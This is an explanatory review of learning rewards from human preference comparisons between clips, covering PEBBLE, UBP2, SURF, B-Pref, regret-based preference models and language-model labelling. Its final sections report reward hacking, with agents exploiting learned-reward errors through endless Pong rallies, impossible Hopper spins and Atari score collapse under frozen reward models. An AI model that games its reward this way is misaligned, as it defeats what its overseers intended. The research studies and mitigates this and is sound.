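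where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states that the agent has already stored. If Hopper has often been on its side, that distance might be 0.1, which gives a bonus of −2.3. If it has rarely been upside down in the air, the distance might be 2, which gives a bonus of 0.7. The agent therefore moves on from states it has visited many times. It doesn't learn to flip this way, but the first clips show more than one kind of failure, and a person has something to compare.

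PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which estimates $Q$ from stored experience, and recomputes the stored rewards to keep them up to date. The deep Q-learning agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari had already avoided out-of-date rewards.

Reusing experience saves human effort indirectly. It helps the agent improve in fewer steps, so the next batch of clips shows better behaviour and the judge's later answers are about movements that matter for the task. Lee and colleagues spread 1,400 questions on the walker and the cheetah over ten sessions, with a session every 20,000 steps.

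With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE's agents did as well as SAC agents trained on the true reward on the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot tasks. These tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm, PPO. Even with up to 2,100 labels, this version did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

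The robot-arm tasks come from another standard collection, Meta-World. Lee and colleagues tried 2,500 to 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. They tried both 25,000 and 50,000 labels for opening a drawer and for sweeping an object into a target area. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks. These label counts are much larger than for the walking robots, but each clip lasted only 10 steps instead of 50, so each answer covered less behaviour.

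In tests on the four-legged robot, recomputing the rewards greatly improved the results, and exploring first improved them further. Exploring first also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

PEBBLE was used to teach a few behaviours that had no standard reward, with the researchers themselves as judges. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 answers, a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200, and Hopper learned to do a backflip from 50. The original backflip took 900 answers, but the two were taught under different conditions, so PEBBLE may not account for the whole reduction. In another demonstration, an agent trained on the standard hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg, and 200 human answers were enough to teach it to use both.

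### Planning to reach informative behaviour

The bonus in PEBBLE rewards any unfamiliar state, even if it is irrelevant to the task. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes exploration more selective by having the agent plan ahead. The agent learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, so it can work out what a sequence of actions would probably do before trying it.

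At each step, the planner samples 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions, depending on the task, and improves on the best ones over six rounds. It scores a sequence of $H$ actions by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\bar r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\bar q + \lambda_q\sigma^q\right).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward predicted by an ensemble, and $\bar q$ is the estimated return after the sequence ends. The $\sigma$ terms measure how much the networks in each ensemble differ in their predictions of the reward, the next state and the later return. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each $\sigma$ term, and the program adjusts them during training.

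Suppose Hopper can repeat a hop with a predicted return of 5 and total bonuses of 0.5, or try an unfamiliar twist with a predicted return of 4 and bonuses of 2. It chooses the twist, which totals 6 against the hop's 5.5, but carries out only the first action before planning again. Once the labels are used up, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks with budgets of 500 to 10,000 labels. Its success rate averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two earlier methods that do not plan. One of these, RUNE, also gives the agent a bonus where its reward models disagree. The comparison did not include PEBBLE itself. The averages cover the whole training run, so they favour methods that learn early. Every method had the same label budgets, so the main result is that agents learned faster from a given number of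 labels. In a smaller test on two tasks, the method still worked well with fewer labels.

Nabail and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for disagreement about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for disagreement about the later return | 74.3% |
| No bonus for disagreement about the next state | 69.8% |
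| No special rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| None of these four | 62.6% |

The last version still plans with a dynamics model but did barely better than the earlier methods, so planning alone doesn't explain the gain. The bonus for disagreement about the reward also made almost no difference, which is surprising because the labels are meant to teach the agent about the reward. Learning how the arm and the objects move seems to have mattered more.

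The rule for choosing pairs is also unusual. It adds the average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. In the earlier table, the flip and the fall score 0.97, the half-turn and the high jump 0.83, and the two hops 0.52. The rule would therefore pick the pair with the most predictable answer, which is the opposite of what choosing by disagreement is meant to do. Nabail and colleagues intended it to favour clips with high predicted reward, where a mistake would mislead the agent most. They also search the agent's entire stored experience for pairs, whereas Hu and colleagues recommend using recent behaviour.

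In their tests on difficult tasks, this rule did better than disagreement or entropy. Choosing pairs by entropy led to an average success rate of only 0.1% at opening a door, although Lee and colleagues had found it useful on several arm tasks. No rule for choosing pairs seems to be reliably best, and the result seems to depend on how the rest of the system works.

The labels in the UBP2 experiments were all synthetic. The method also had trouble when the agent had to learn from images instead of exact measurements, and in that setting the methods without planning did better on the cheetah task.

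### Getting more training out of each label

A large pool of unlabelled clips is available without human effort. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses it to create pseudo-labels, which are the reward model's own confident predictions. If the program accepts only predictions with a probability of at least 0.99, a pair with a clear flip and a clear fall might pass, and the reward model would then train on it as if a person had preferred the flip. The prediction for the half-turn and the high jump would fall below the threshold.

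A pseudo-label contains no new information about what people want. If the reward model is confident but wrong that people prefer high jumps to half-turns, pseudo-labels will reinforce the mistake. A high threshold makes this less likely, but it also limits how much each pseudo-label can change the model. As with real labels, the push on each step's reward is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the chosen answer. With a threshold of 0.99, the push is at most 0.01 when the pseudo-label is made. A new human label on a pair the model rates as even gives a push of 0.5, so the benefit of pseudo-labels has to come from using many of them.

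SURF also crops the clips. If a person preferred one 60-step clip to another, the program can cut a 50-step piece from each and keep the same label. Each clip has 11 possible starting points for the cut, which gives 121 versions of one comparison. These versions overlap heavily and repeat the same opinion, so they provide less information than 121 separate answers, but they make it harder for the reward model to memorise exact clips. Cropping may make the label wrong if it removes the decisive moment, such as a landing in the last few steps. Park and colleagues found that pseudo-labels and cropping together let PEBBLE learn more from a given number of synthetic labels, on both walking and arm tasks.

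### Simulated judges that make mistakes

Synthetic labels come from a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. They are convenient, but experiments that use them understate how many labels would be needed from people. If human labels were only half as efficient as synthetic ones, as in the worst of the 2017 robot tasks, a task that took PEBBLE 1,400 synthetic labels would take 2,800 human ones.

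*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel, replaces the perfect judge with several imperfect ones. One of them chooses between clips of $H$ steps with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,(r^1_t-r^2_t)\right)}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes the judge nearly always pick the better clip, and a $\beta$ of 0 makes the choice random. Here $\gamma$ describes the judge's memory, not the agent's discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward 10 steps before the end of the clip has 35% of the weight of the last one. Other simulated judges call a tie when two clips are close, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or give the wrong answer at a fixed rate.

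Wrong answers were a serious problem even at a rate of 10%, the upper end of what Ibarz and colleagues saw in their annotators. Researchers have since developed training methods that tolerate such errors. The benchmark is still based only on a guess about how people make mistakes. Each simulated judge starts from a known reward, adds up the rewards in the clip in some way, and then makes a particular kind of mistake. The benchmark doesn't cover people who judge clips differently.

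### Asking a model instead of a person

Large language models can compare two pieces of behaviour that are described in words. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests this in small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. A program writes a summary of each trajectory, including whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and any important events. The language model reads the instructions and two summaries, then answers with a number that means the first is better, the second is better or they are tied.

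A reward model learns from these answers in the usual way, except that its loss has an extra term, $\lambda(r_1^2+r_2^2)$, which keeps the rewards small. The term also fixes the additive constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined, because adding 10 to every reward now increases the loss.

The agent learned to open the door in about 50,000 steps, less than half the number it needed with the original reward. That reward was zero until the agent succeeded, so almost any guidance would have helped. Shen and colleagues then added one sentence to the language model's instructions to make the agent drop the key exactly three times before opening the door, and it largely learned to do so. In a second grid world, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, it also learned better than with the original reward or a hand-made alternative.

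The researchers did most of the difficult work before the language model received any input. In the key task, the reward model received only three numbers, which they had picked by hand, as in the small systems from before 2017: whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. From these numbers, a person could also easily write a reward by hand, for example by subtracting the squared difference between the number of drops and three. Shen and colleagues measured how well the agents learned, but not whether people would have given the same answers as the language model.

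Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, remove the need for a written summary. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues gave such a model a description of the task and images of the agent's behaviour, and asked which image showed more progress. A still image may show whether a drawer is open, but not whether a backflip is going well.

Another option is to train a model specifically to compare robot videos, as Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did in *VLP*. They used rules to decide which videos in the training data were preferred. For example, if the instruction is to open a drawer, a video of a robot opening the drawer is preferred to one of it pressing a button. The trained model can then label clips for new tasks without human annotation, but its labels match people's preferences only as far as the rules do.

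### Reusing labels from other tasks

If people have already judged a robot arm closing a drawer and pressing a button, they may not need to start again when it has to open a door. An earlier approach by Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on about ten tasks so that it could adapt quickly to a new one, but it needed thousands of labels for each of those tasks and hundreds or thousands more for the new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 human labels for each earlier task and none for the new one.

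One method first trains a network that turns each clip into a list of numbers, $z$. It represents a comparison by the difference between the two clips' lists, $z_A - z_B$, because the label depends on how the clips differ rather than on how good either one is. A second network compresses these differences. It is trained to give comparisons from different tasks similar averages and spreads, while keeping the information about which clip the human preferred. A reward model learns from the same data.

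On the new task, the robot starts with this reward model and trains with PEBBLE. The program uses optimal transport to match each new pair of clips with labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. It finds the matching that keeps the distances between new pairs as close as possible to the distances between their labelled matches. It then labels each new pair by a weighted vote of its matches. If the three best matches have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the labels of the first two favour clip A, then A wins with 0.9 of the vote.

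Not every vote deserves the same trust. The program also checks how well the second network can reconstruct the new comparison after compressing it. A large error suggests that the comparison is unlike anything in the earlier tasks. The weight of the label in training is

$$w = (\text{winning share of the vote}) \times e^{-D/\bar D},$$

where $D$ is the reconstruction error and $\bar D$ is the average error on the earlier tasks. With a share of 0.9 and an average error, the weight is 0.33. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.04, and the label hardly counts. Early in training, the program mostly uses comparisons with small errors, and it adds less familiar ones later.

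Wang and colleagues tested this on five Meta-World tasks, two tasks from Robosuite, another robot-arm simulator, and a walking task. For each Meta-World task, they used three others as sources, which required 300 human labels in total. The annotators were graduate students and staff who had seen robot-arm tasks before. The agents learned faster than those trained with earlier transfer methods or with labels from RL-VLM-F. They also did as well as agents trained on the true reward, and sometimes better, probably because they started with a partly trained reward model.

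The abstract says that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback, but the experiments don't quite show this. The baseline behind the claim got its labels from a program with access to the true reward. Such labels are usually at least as useful as human ones, so the claim could still be true. One baseline, an adaptation of Hejna and Sadigh's method, did get 100 human labels on the new task, and it performed poorly. But its designers intended it for about ten thousand earlier labels, and here it had only a few hundred.

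When the earlier tasks came from a different robot, the accuracy of PrefO2O's labels fell only modestly, while that of RL-VLM-F's collapsed. This collapse is also hard to explain, because RL-VLM-F judges images of the new task and doesn't use labels from earlier tasks. This makes the comparison with RL-VLM-F less convincing.

Wang and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. The arm stacked two cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier transfer method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 attempts at stacking and 1 at moving the object. With so few attempts, 7 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, but the new method did better than PEARL on both tasks.

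The method probably transfers fairly general preferences. Wang and colleagues found that the preferred clip in a pair tended to be the one in which the arm got closer to the object, moved in a straighter line and moved more smoothly. Getting closer to the object had the strongest relationship with the labels. Such preferences are useful for most tasks in which an arm has to reach something. However, no label or instruction describes the new task, so the method can't learn a goal that the earlier tasks give no hint of, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if people had only judged Hopper on standing and hopping, their labels wouldn't teach it to flip, and someone would still have to compare some flips.

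## What does a choice between two clips reveal about the reward?

Suppose one clip ends just after Hopper has jumped with plenty of backward spin, and another ends as it starts to topple forwards. Neither clip contains a flip or a crash, but most people would probably choose the first because they can see what is about to happen. The standard loss does not account for what people expect to happen after a clip ends. It is based on the assumption that they compare partial returns, so training can fit the choice only by raising the rewards for the steps inside the first clip.

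Knox and colleagues argue that this assumption leaves out how good the agent's situation is at the start and end of a clip. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The scrape lowers its reward, so the first car has the higher partial return, although most people would say that the second car did better. The problem is worst in tasks where the reward stays the same until the end, such as chess. Most short clips of a chess game end before anyone has won or lost, so under this assumption people should choose between them at random.

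Luck can also raise a clip's partial return. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return even if buying the ticket was a bad decision.

### Partial return and regret

The standard model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\Big).$$

Knox and colleagues replace the partial return with regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of optimal ones. Let $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ be the value of a state, the value of an action and the advantage of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a clip is

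$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t),$$

and the probability becomes

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(2) - \text{regret}(1)\big).$$

An optimal action has an advantage of 0, so a clip of optimal actions has a regret of 0. Every other clip has a positive regret. If each action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, leaving

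$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

This is the best return the agent could have had from the start of the clip, minus both what it earned during the clip and the best return it can still get from the end of the clip.

Suppose an agent starts 5 steps from its goal and receives a reward of -1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

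| | Best return at the start | Partial return | Best return after the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The two clips have equal partial returns, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

When chance affects the outcome, regret depends on the decision, not on the result. Buying a winning lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was the same.

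The two models agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and if each action has only one possible outcome. The starting values are then equal and nothing follows either clip. The choice between the models therefore matters most for clips cut from the middle of a trajectory, which the 2017 method uses.

### Could unlimited labels reveal the right behaviour?

Knox and colleagues first compare the two models in theory, leaving aside how people actually choose. They imagine a judge who follows one model exactly and compares every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. They call that model identifiable if a reward learned from the judge's choices always has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

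"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal clips have the lowest possible regret, so no other clip is preferred to them more than half the time. The labels therefore show which clips, and so which actions, are optimal. Any learned reward that reproduces the labels must rank the same clips highest, so it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward.

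The partial return model can fail this test in three situations, one of which is when the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of a reward of 11 and a reward of −10. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the agent should take it. If a win gave 9 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But a judge who always picks the clip with the higher partial return gives the same answers in both cases, preferring a win to safety and safety to a loss. Under the regret model, the judge prefers both the winning and losing clips to the safe clip when a win gives 11, but prefers the safe clip to both when a win gives 9.

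The same failure can occur without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a maze through an exit with a reward of −10, or take two ordinary steps with a reward of −4 each. The two steps are better, with a total reward of −8. If the reward for each step were −6, the exit would be better. A judge who compares single steps and never errs would prefer an ordinary step to the exit in both versions, so the labels can't show which route is better.

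Noisy answers can solve this problem, because how often a judge prefers one clip to another shows how much better it is. But then the method depends on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the logistic function describes, which Knox and colleagues call "an undesirable crutch".

Partial return also fails when episodes differ in length, because adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy without changing any comparison of partial returns. If the labels depend on regret instead, such a shift changes which actions are optimal and therefore changes the labels.

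The remaining failure is that comparisons of one-step clips can reveal the rewards but not the discount factor $\gamma$, which can change what the agent should do. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or take nothing now and 2 on the next step. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth 1.8 and the agent should wait, but if $\gamma = 0.4$, it is worth only 0.8 and the agent should take the 1 now.

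These results concern ideal judges, and real datasets are finite. Knox and colleagues tested both models on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, training each on synthetic labels it had generated. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 worlds and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the numbers were 96 and 91. Partial return therefore usually worked despite its theoretical failures, but regret labels were more informative when the judge followed the regret model.

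### Which model describes people better?

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Ordinary road costs 1 dollar per move and brick road costs 2. Some cells contain a coin worth 1 dollar or a roadblock that costs 1. The researchers designed the game so that participants could easily recognise bad moves but would struggle to find the best route.

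Participants first drove the van on small practice maps and then on the real one. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell" for each pair. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

The researchers knew the true rewards and could calculate the optimal values exactly, so they could check how well each model predicted the answers. They also fitted a more flexible model that gives separate weights to the value at the start, the partial return and the value at the end. These are the average losses on answers that the models had not been fitted to:

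| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights | 0.548 |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted people's choices well. Its loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for the partial return model. Both may have done poorly partly because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but they probably disagree more often on these pairs than they would in an ordinary set of clips.

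The fitted weights are more informative than the losses. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value at the end had a weight of 0.94 and the value at the start had a weight of −0.53. These weights would be 1 and −1 under the regret model, and both would be 0 under partial return. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made in the clip, but they only half corrected for where it began, so a van that starts in a good position seems to get some credit for it.

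Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more human answers, although the regret model's average return was nearly always higher. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal driving more often. The partial return model achieved these results only after the researchers collected a second batch of answers designed to improve its performance. With the first batch alone, it led to worse driving than random moves. The second batch included clips that ended early, padded with empty steps worth 0, so that some comparisons showed whether an extra move was good or bad.

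The study gives good evidence that people judge a clip by more than the rewards inside it. It gives weaker evidence that they judge by regret in particular, because the flexible model fitted better and the participants had learned the rules of one small game. Someone watching Hopper for the first time may have a much poorer idea of the best next movement.

### The cost of using regret

The regret model assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true when the judge has little expertise. They also had to assume that people favour good decisions even when bad luck spoils the outcome, and they think people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

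Regret is also harder to compute than partial return. Partial return is just the sum of the reward model's outputs, but regret depends on the best possible return, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. In principle, the program would have to solve the whole reinforcement learning problem again after every adjustment to the reward.

Knox and colleagues avoided this with a library of 70 policies, each optimal for some randomly chosen reward. For each policy, the program calculates in advance what the van will encounter starting from each cell. Suppose a policy drives over four cells of ordinary road and then reaches the destination. If each road cell gives a reward of −1 and the destination gives 50, the return is 46. If the learned reward for a road cell changes to −2, the program can calculate the new return, 42, without training or running the policy again. It estimates the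 optimal value from the policies with the highest returns.

This works for a reward that is a weighted sum of six features. A deep network that learns from images has no such list, and choosing a useful library of policies for Hopper would be difficult. Even in the small game, learning with regret was slower, and the loss fluctuated so much that the researchers kept the best result from the whole run instead of the last one.

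### Judging by what the agent will do next

Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the optimal policy and so can't meaningfully estimate regret. The model behind their formula for clip length asks less of the judge, who only has to guess how well the current policy will do after the clip. Leaving out the judge's error, the score of an $L$-step clip is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}Q_\pi(s_L,a_L),$$

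where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip. The last term covers both the final action and everything after it.

Like regret, this score ranks a clip that moves towards a goal above one that starts in the same place and moves away, but it does not subtract the value at the start. Suppose one clip begins 10 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps closer, while another begins 3 steps from the goal and moves 2 steps further away. Assume no discounting, a reward of −1 per step, and an agent that goes straight to the goal after each clip.

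| | Partial return | Regret | Reward plus later return |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 steps away to 8 | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| From 3 steps away to 5 | −2 | 4 | −7 |
| Probability of choosing the first clip | 50% | 98% | 5% |

The disagreement is about whether an agent should get credit for starting close to the goal. People in the delivery study seem to have fallen between the two positions, and the weights fitted to their answers would slightly favour the first clip. Knox and colleagues also tested a similar model, which assumes that the agent behaves optimally after the clip instead of following its current policy. Regret did at least as well for learning rewards from the human answers.

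Labels that depend on the current policy also go out of date, as approval does in COACH. A clip that ends with Hopper in a deep crouch has little value while the agent always falls over from there, but it becomes valuable once the agent can jump. Regret is measured against optimal behaviour, so an old label stays valid if the judge was right about what is optimal. Assmus and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting new labels for each batch of behaviour, but this requires many labels. Their experiments used only synthetic labels, so they do not test whether people think ahead in this way.

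### When the learned reward is really an advantage

Most systems still use the partial return loss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the partial return and regret models both add up one number per step and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two clips' totals. The loss is the same whether that number is a reward or an advantage. If the labels come from regret, the network's output therefore approximates the optimal advantage $A^*$, and the agent then trains on it as if it were a reward.

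This mistake is harmless if the advantages are exact. In the example with the goal 5 steps away, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. In any state, the best action has an advantage of 0, so the highest total the agent can get is 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, and the discount factor doesn't change them.

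The mistake can even make training easier. Shaping the true reward with the potential $\Phi(s) = V^*(s)$ gives the advantages. Without discounting, a move from 5 to 4 steps from the goal then earns $-1 + (-4) - (-5) = 0$, so the agent gets immediate feedback on whether the move was good. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the approximate advantages than from the true reward.

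If the numbers are advantages, however, training is unnecessary, because the agent can pick the action with the highest number in each state. Training a policy to maximise their sum takes extra time and can introduce an error, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the additive constant.

Suppose the network's outputs are all 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Walking straight to the goal earns 7.5, but stepping forwards and back earns 1 per round trip and can be repeated forever. Without discounting, an agent that maximises the sum therefore never finishes, though one that always takes the step with the highest output still walks to the goal. If the outputs are instead so low that every loop has a negative total, an agent that maximises the sum will try to end the episode even when it should keep going.

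Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and the best loop's total correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those. Adding empty steps worth 0 after the end of an episode, as in the second batch of the delivery study, moved the highest number in each state closer to 0 but did not completely remove the bias.

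They suggest that this may explain why the partial return loss works so well in practice even though it describes people's choices poorly. The explanation is plausible, but the labels in these experiments were synthetic, generated from exact regret. It also isn't needed to explain the many successes with synthetic labels in robotics and Atari, because those labels did come from partial returns.

The same interpretation applies to chatbots that developers train on comparisons of single answers. Developers usually train the chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer alone, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a good answer should also help later in the conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes those later effects, so the highest-scoring answer is the right one. The code would be the same under both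 interpretations. Knox and colleagues did not test whether people who compare chatbot answers judge by regret.

### Can instructions change how people judge?

If people don't judge clips the way the loss assumes, researchers can change the loss or try to change how people judge. Christiano and colleagues took the second approach, telling contractors to consider only what they saw in the clip. This instruction pushes people towards judging by partial return, as the loss assumes. But following it means ignoring useful information, such as whether Hopper's jump is about to become a flip.

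*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) tests whether people can adapt to a given preference model. In three separate studies, the researchers showed participants the quantities a model uses, trained them to follow a model, or changed the question they answered. All three approaches significantly affected the answers.

Researchers can show people the partial return or regret of each clip only if they already know the true reward, in which case they don't need to learn it. Training people on a task with a known reward, or asking a better question, is more practical. The theoretical results suggest steering people towards judging clips by regret when they know the task well, because their answers would then give more information about the right behaviour. A beginner may find "which clip shows better decisions?" harder to answer than "in which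 clip do better things happen?"

### Mistakes and disagreements

All these models treat the randomness in people's answers as noise around a single true reward. Realistic error rates did little harm in most of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari tests. But an answer that disagrees with the game's score may not be a mistake. Someone who prefers the car that escapes the wall is choosing the clip with the lower partial return, so a researcher who checks answers against partial returns would record an error.

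The 2017 work assumed that 10% of answers are random. Knox and colleagues added a rate of random answers to each of their models and fitted it to the delivery data, but the predictions got no better. They had already removed participants who seemed inattentive, so the assumption might still help with less careful judges.

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, tried to make the reward model itself less sensitive to inconsistent labels. For each step, their network produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over a set of hidden numbers, draws a sample from it and turns the sample into a reward. An extra term in the loss pulls every distribution towards the same standard bell curve. A strong pull makes the distributions for different steps similar and keeps the rewards within a narrow range, so a few contradictory labels can't change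 them drastically. Xue and colleagues expected a weak pull to work best but found that a strong one was crucial.

They also train several reward models and give more weight to those whose distribution is further from the standard one. If the distances for three models are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the weights are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.54. They reason that a model that has learned nothing about a step will stay near the standard distribution. But a large distance doesn't guarantee that the model has learned something correct, since it could have memorised a bad label.

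Xue and colleagues added this to PEBBLE and tested it on walking robots and robot arms. For each task, they simulated 100 annotators with the same kinds of imperfection as the judges in B-Pref and error rates from 0 to 20%. They report that the method effectively restored the performance PEBBLE lost with these annotators.

Despite the title, the annotators barely disagree about what they want, since they all start from the same true reward and depart from it only through forgetfulness, indifference or error. Real people might want different backflips. If 60% of judges prefer a high flip and 40% prefer a lower one with a clean landing, a standard reward model scores the high flip about 0.4 higher. It would learn the same difference if every judge found the two nearly equal and chose the high one 60% of the time. In both cases, an agent maximising the reward goes for height. That may be fine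 when the judges hardly care, but in the first case it overrides the 40% who clearly prefer the clean landing.

Knox and colleagues pool different people's preferences and acknowledge that this is convenient but flawed. More labels of the same kind would not separate the two cases, but recording who gave each answer and asking each person the same question more than once would help. Judges who find the flips nearly equal will sometimes change their answer, while those who really want a clean landing will choose it again.

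## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the learned reward?

Even if all the judges agree and answer carefully, the reward model learns only from the clips they compared, and its predictions for other behaviour are guesses. The agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and this search favours behaviour the model overrates.

Suppose Hopper can choose among 100 movements that are all equally good, and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The agent learns the movement with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction will typically be about 2.5 points too high. With 10,000 movements, the typical overestimate grows to about 3.9 points.

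Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, then on average

$$\text{real gain} = \text{predicted gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of true rewards}}{\text{variance of true rewards} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

With equal variances, a predicted gain of 4 is a real gain of 2, and under these assumptions more optimisation never lowers the true reward. If the true reward does fall, the most likely reason is that the reward model's errors get worse as the agent leaves the behaviour people have judged. For example, if the labelled clips show Hopper rotating at moderate speeds, and faster was always better in those clips, the reward model may also give high rewards to speeds at which the robot can't land.

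An agent that spins this fast scores highly on the learned reward but does poorly at what people wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. When further training on the learned reward lowers the true reward, they call it overoptimisation.

### Labels from early training only

In one 2017 test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, using 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The agents did poorly. As they improved, they reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

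In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little about how to win a point.

This test doesn't show whether the agents needed new labels throughout training or just labels from better play. Ibarz and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations in 2018. They froze the reward model from their most successful run on each Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had already learned from 6,800 labels covering every stage of the first agent's progress.

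A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, although a finished model should make learning easier because the agent never has to train on nearly meaningless rewards. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score collapsed.

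A reward model that guided one agent to a good score was not safe for another agent to optimise. The new agent learned along a different path and found loopholes that the first had missed or not had time to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues trace some of these loopholes to timing. The learned reward matched the game's score closely across stretches of 1,000 steps but less closely across stretches of 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late. For example, if the reward for picking up a key begins just before the agent touches it, the agent might gain more by hovering next to the key than by picking it up.

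### Why online feedback repaired the loopholes

With online feedback, an agent that exploits an error in the reward model also reveals it to the judge. The agent repeats the overrated behaviour, so the behaviour appears in more of the clips. The judge prefers the other clip in those pairs, training lowers the predicted reward for the behaviour, and the agent stops pursuing it. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it.

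Online feedback takes time to correct the learned reward. They sometimes saw the true score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Their labelling schedule may also have slowed corrections late in a run, since new labels were arriving at only about 9% of the initial rate by the end. Still, they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games.

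### Reward pits

Online feedback can't fix a problem caused by the annotators' own preferences. When the Atari annotators favoured promising exploration, the agent got stuck in what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits".

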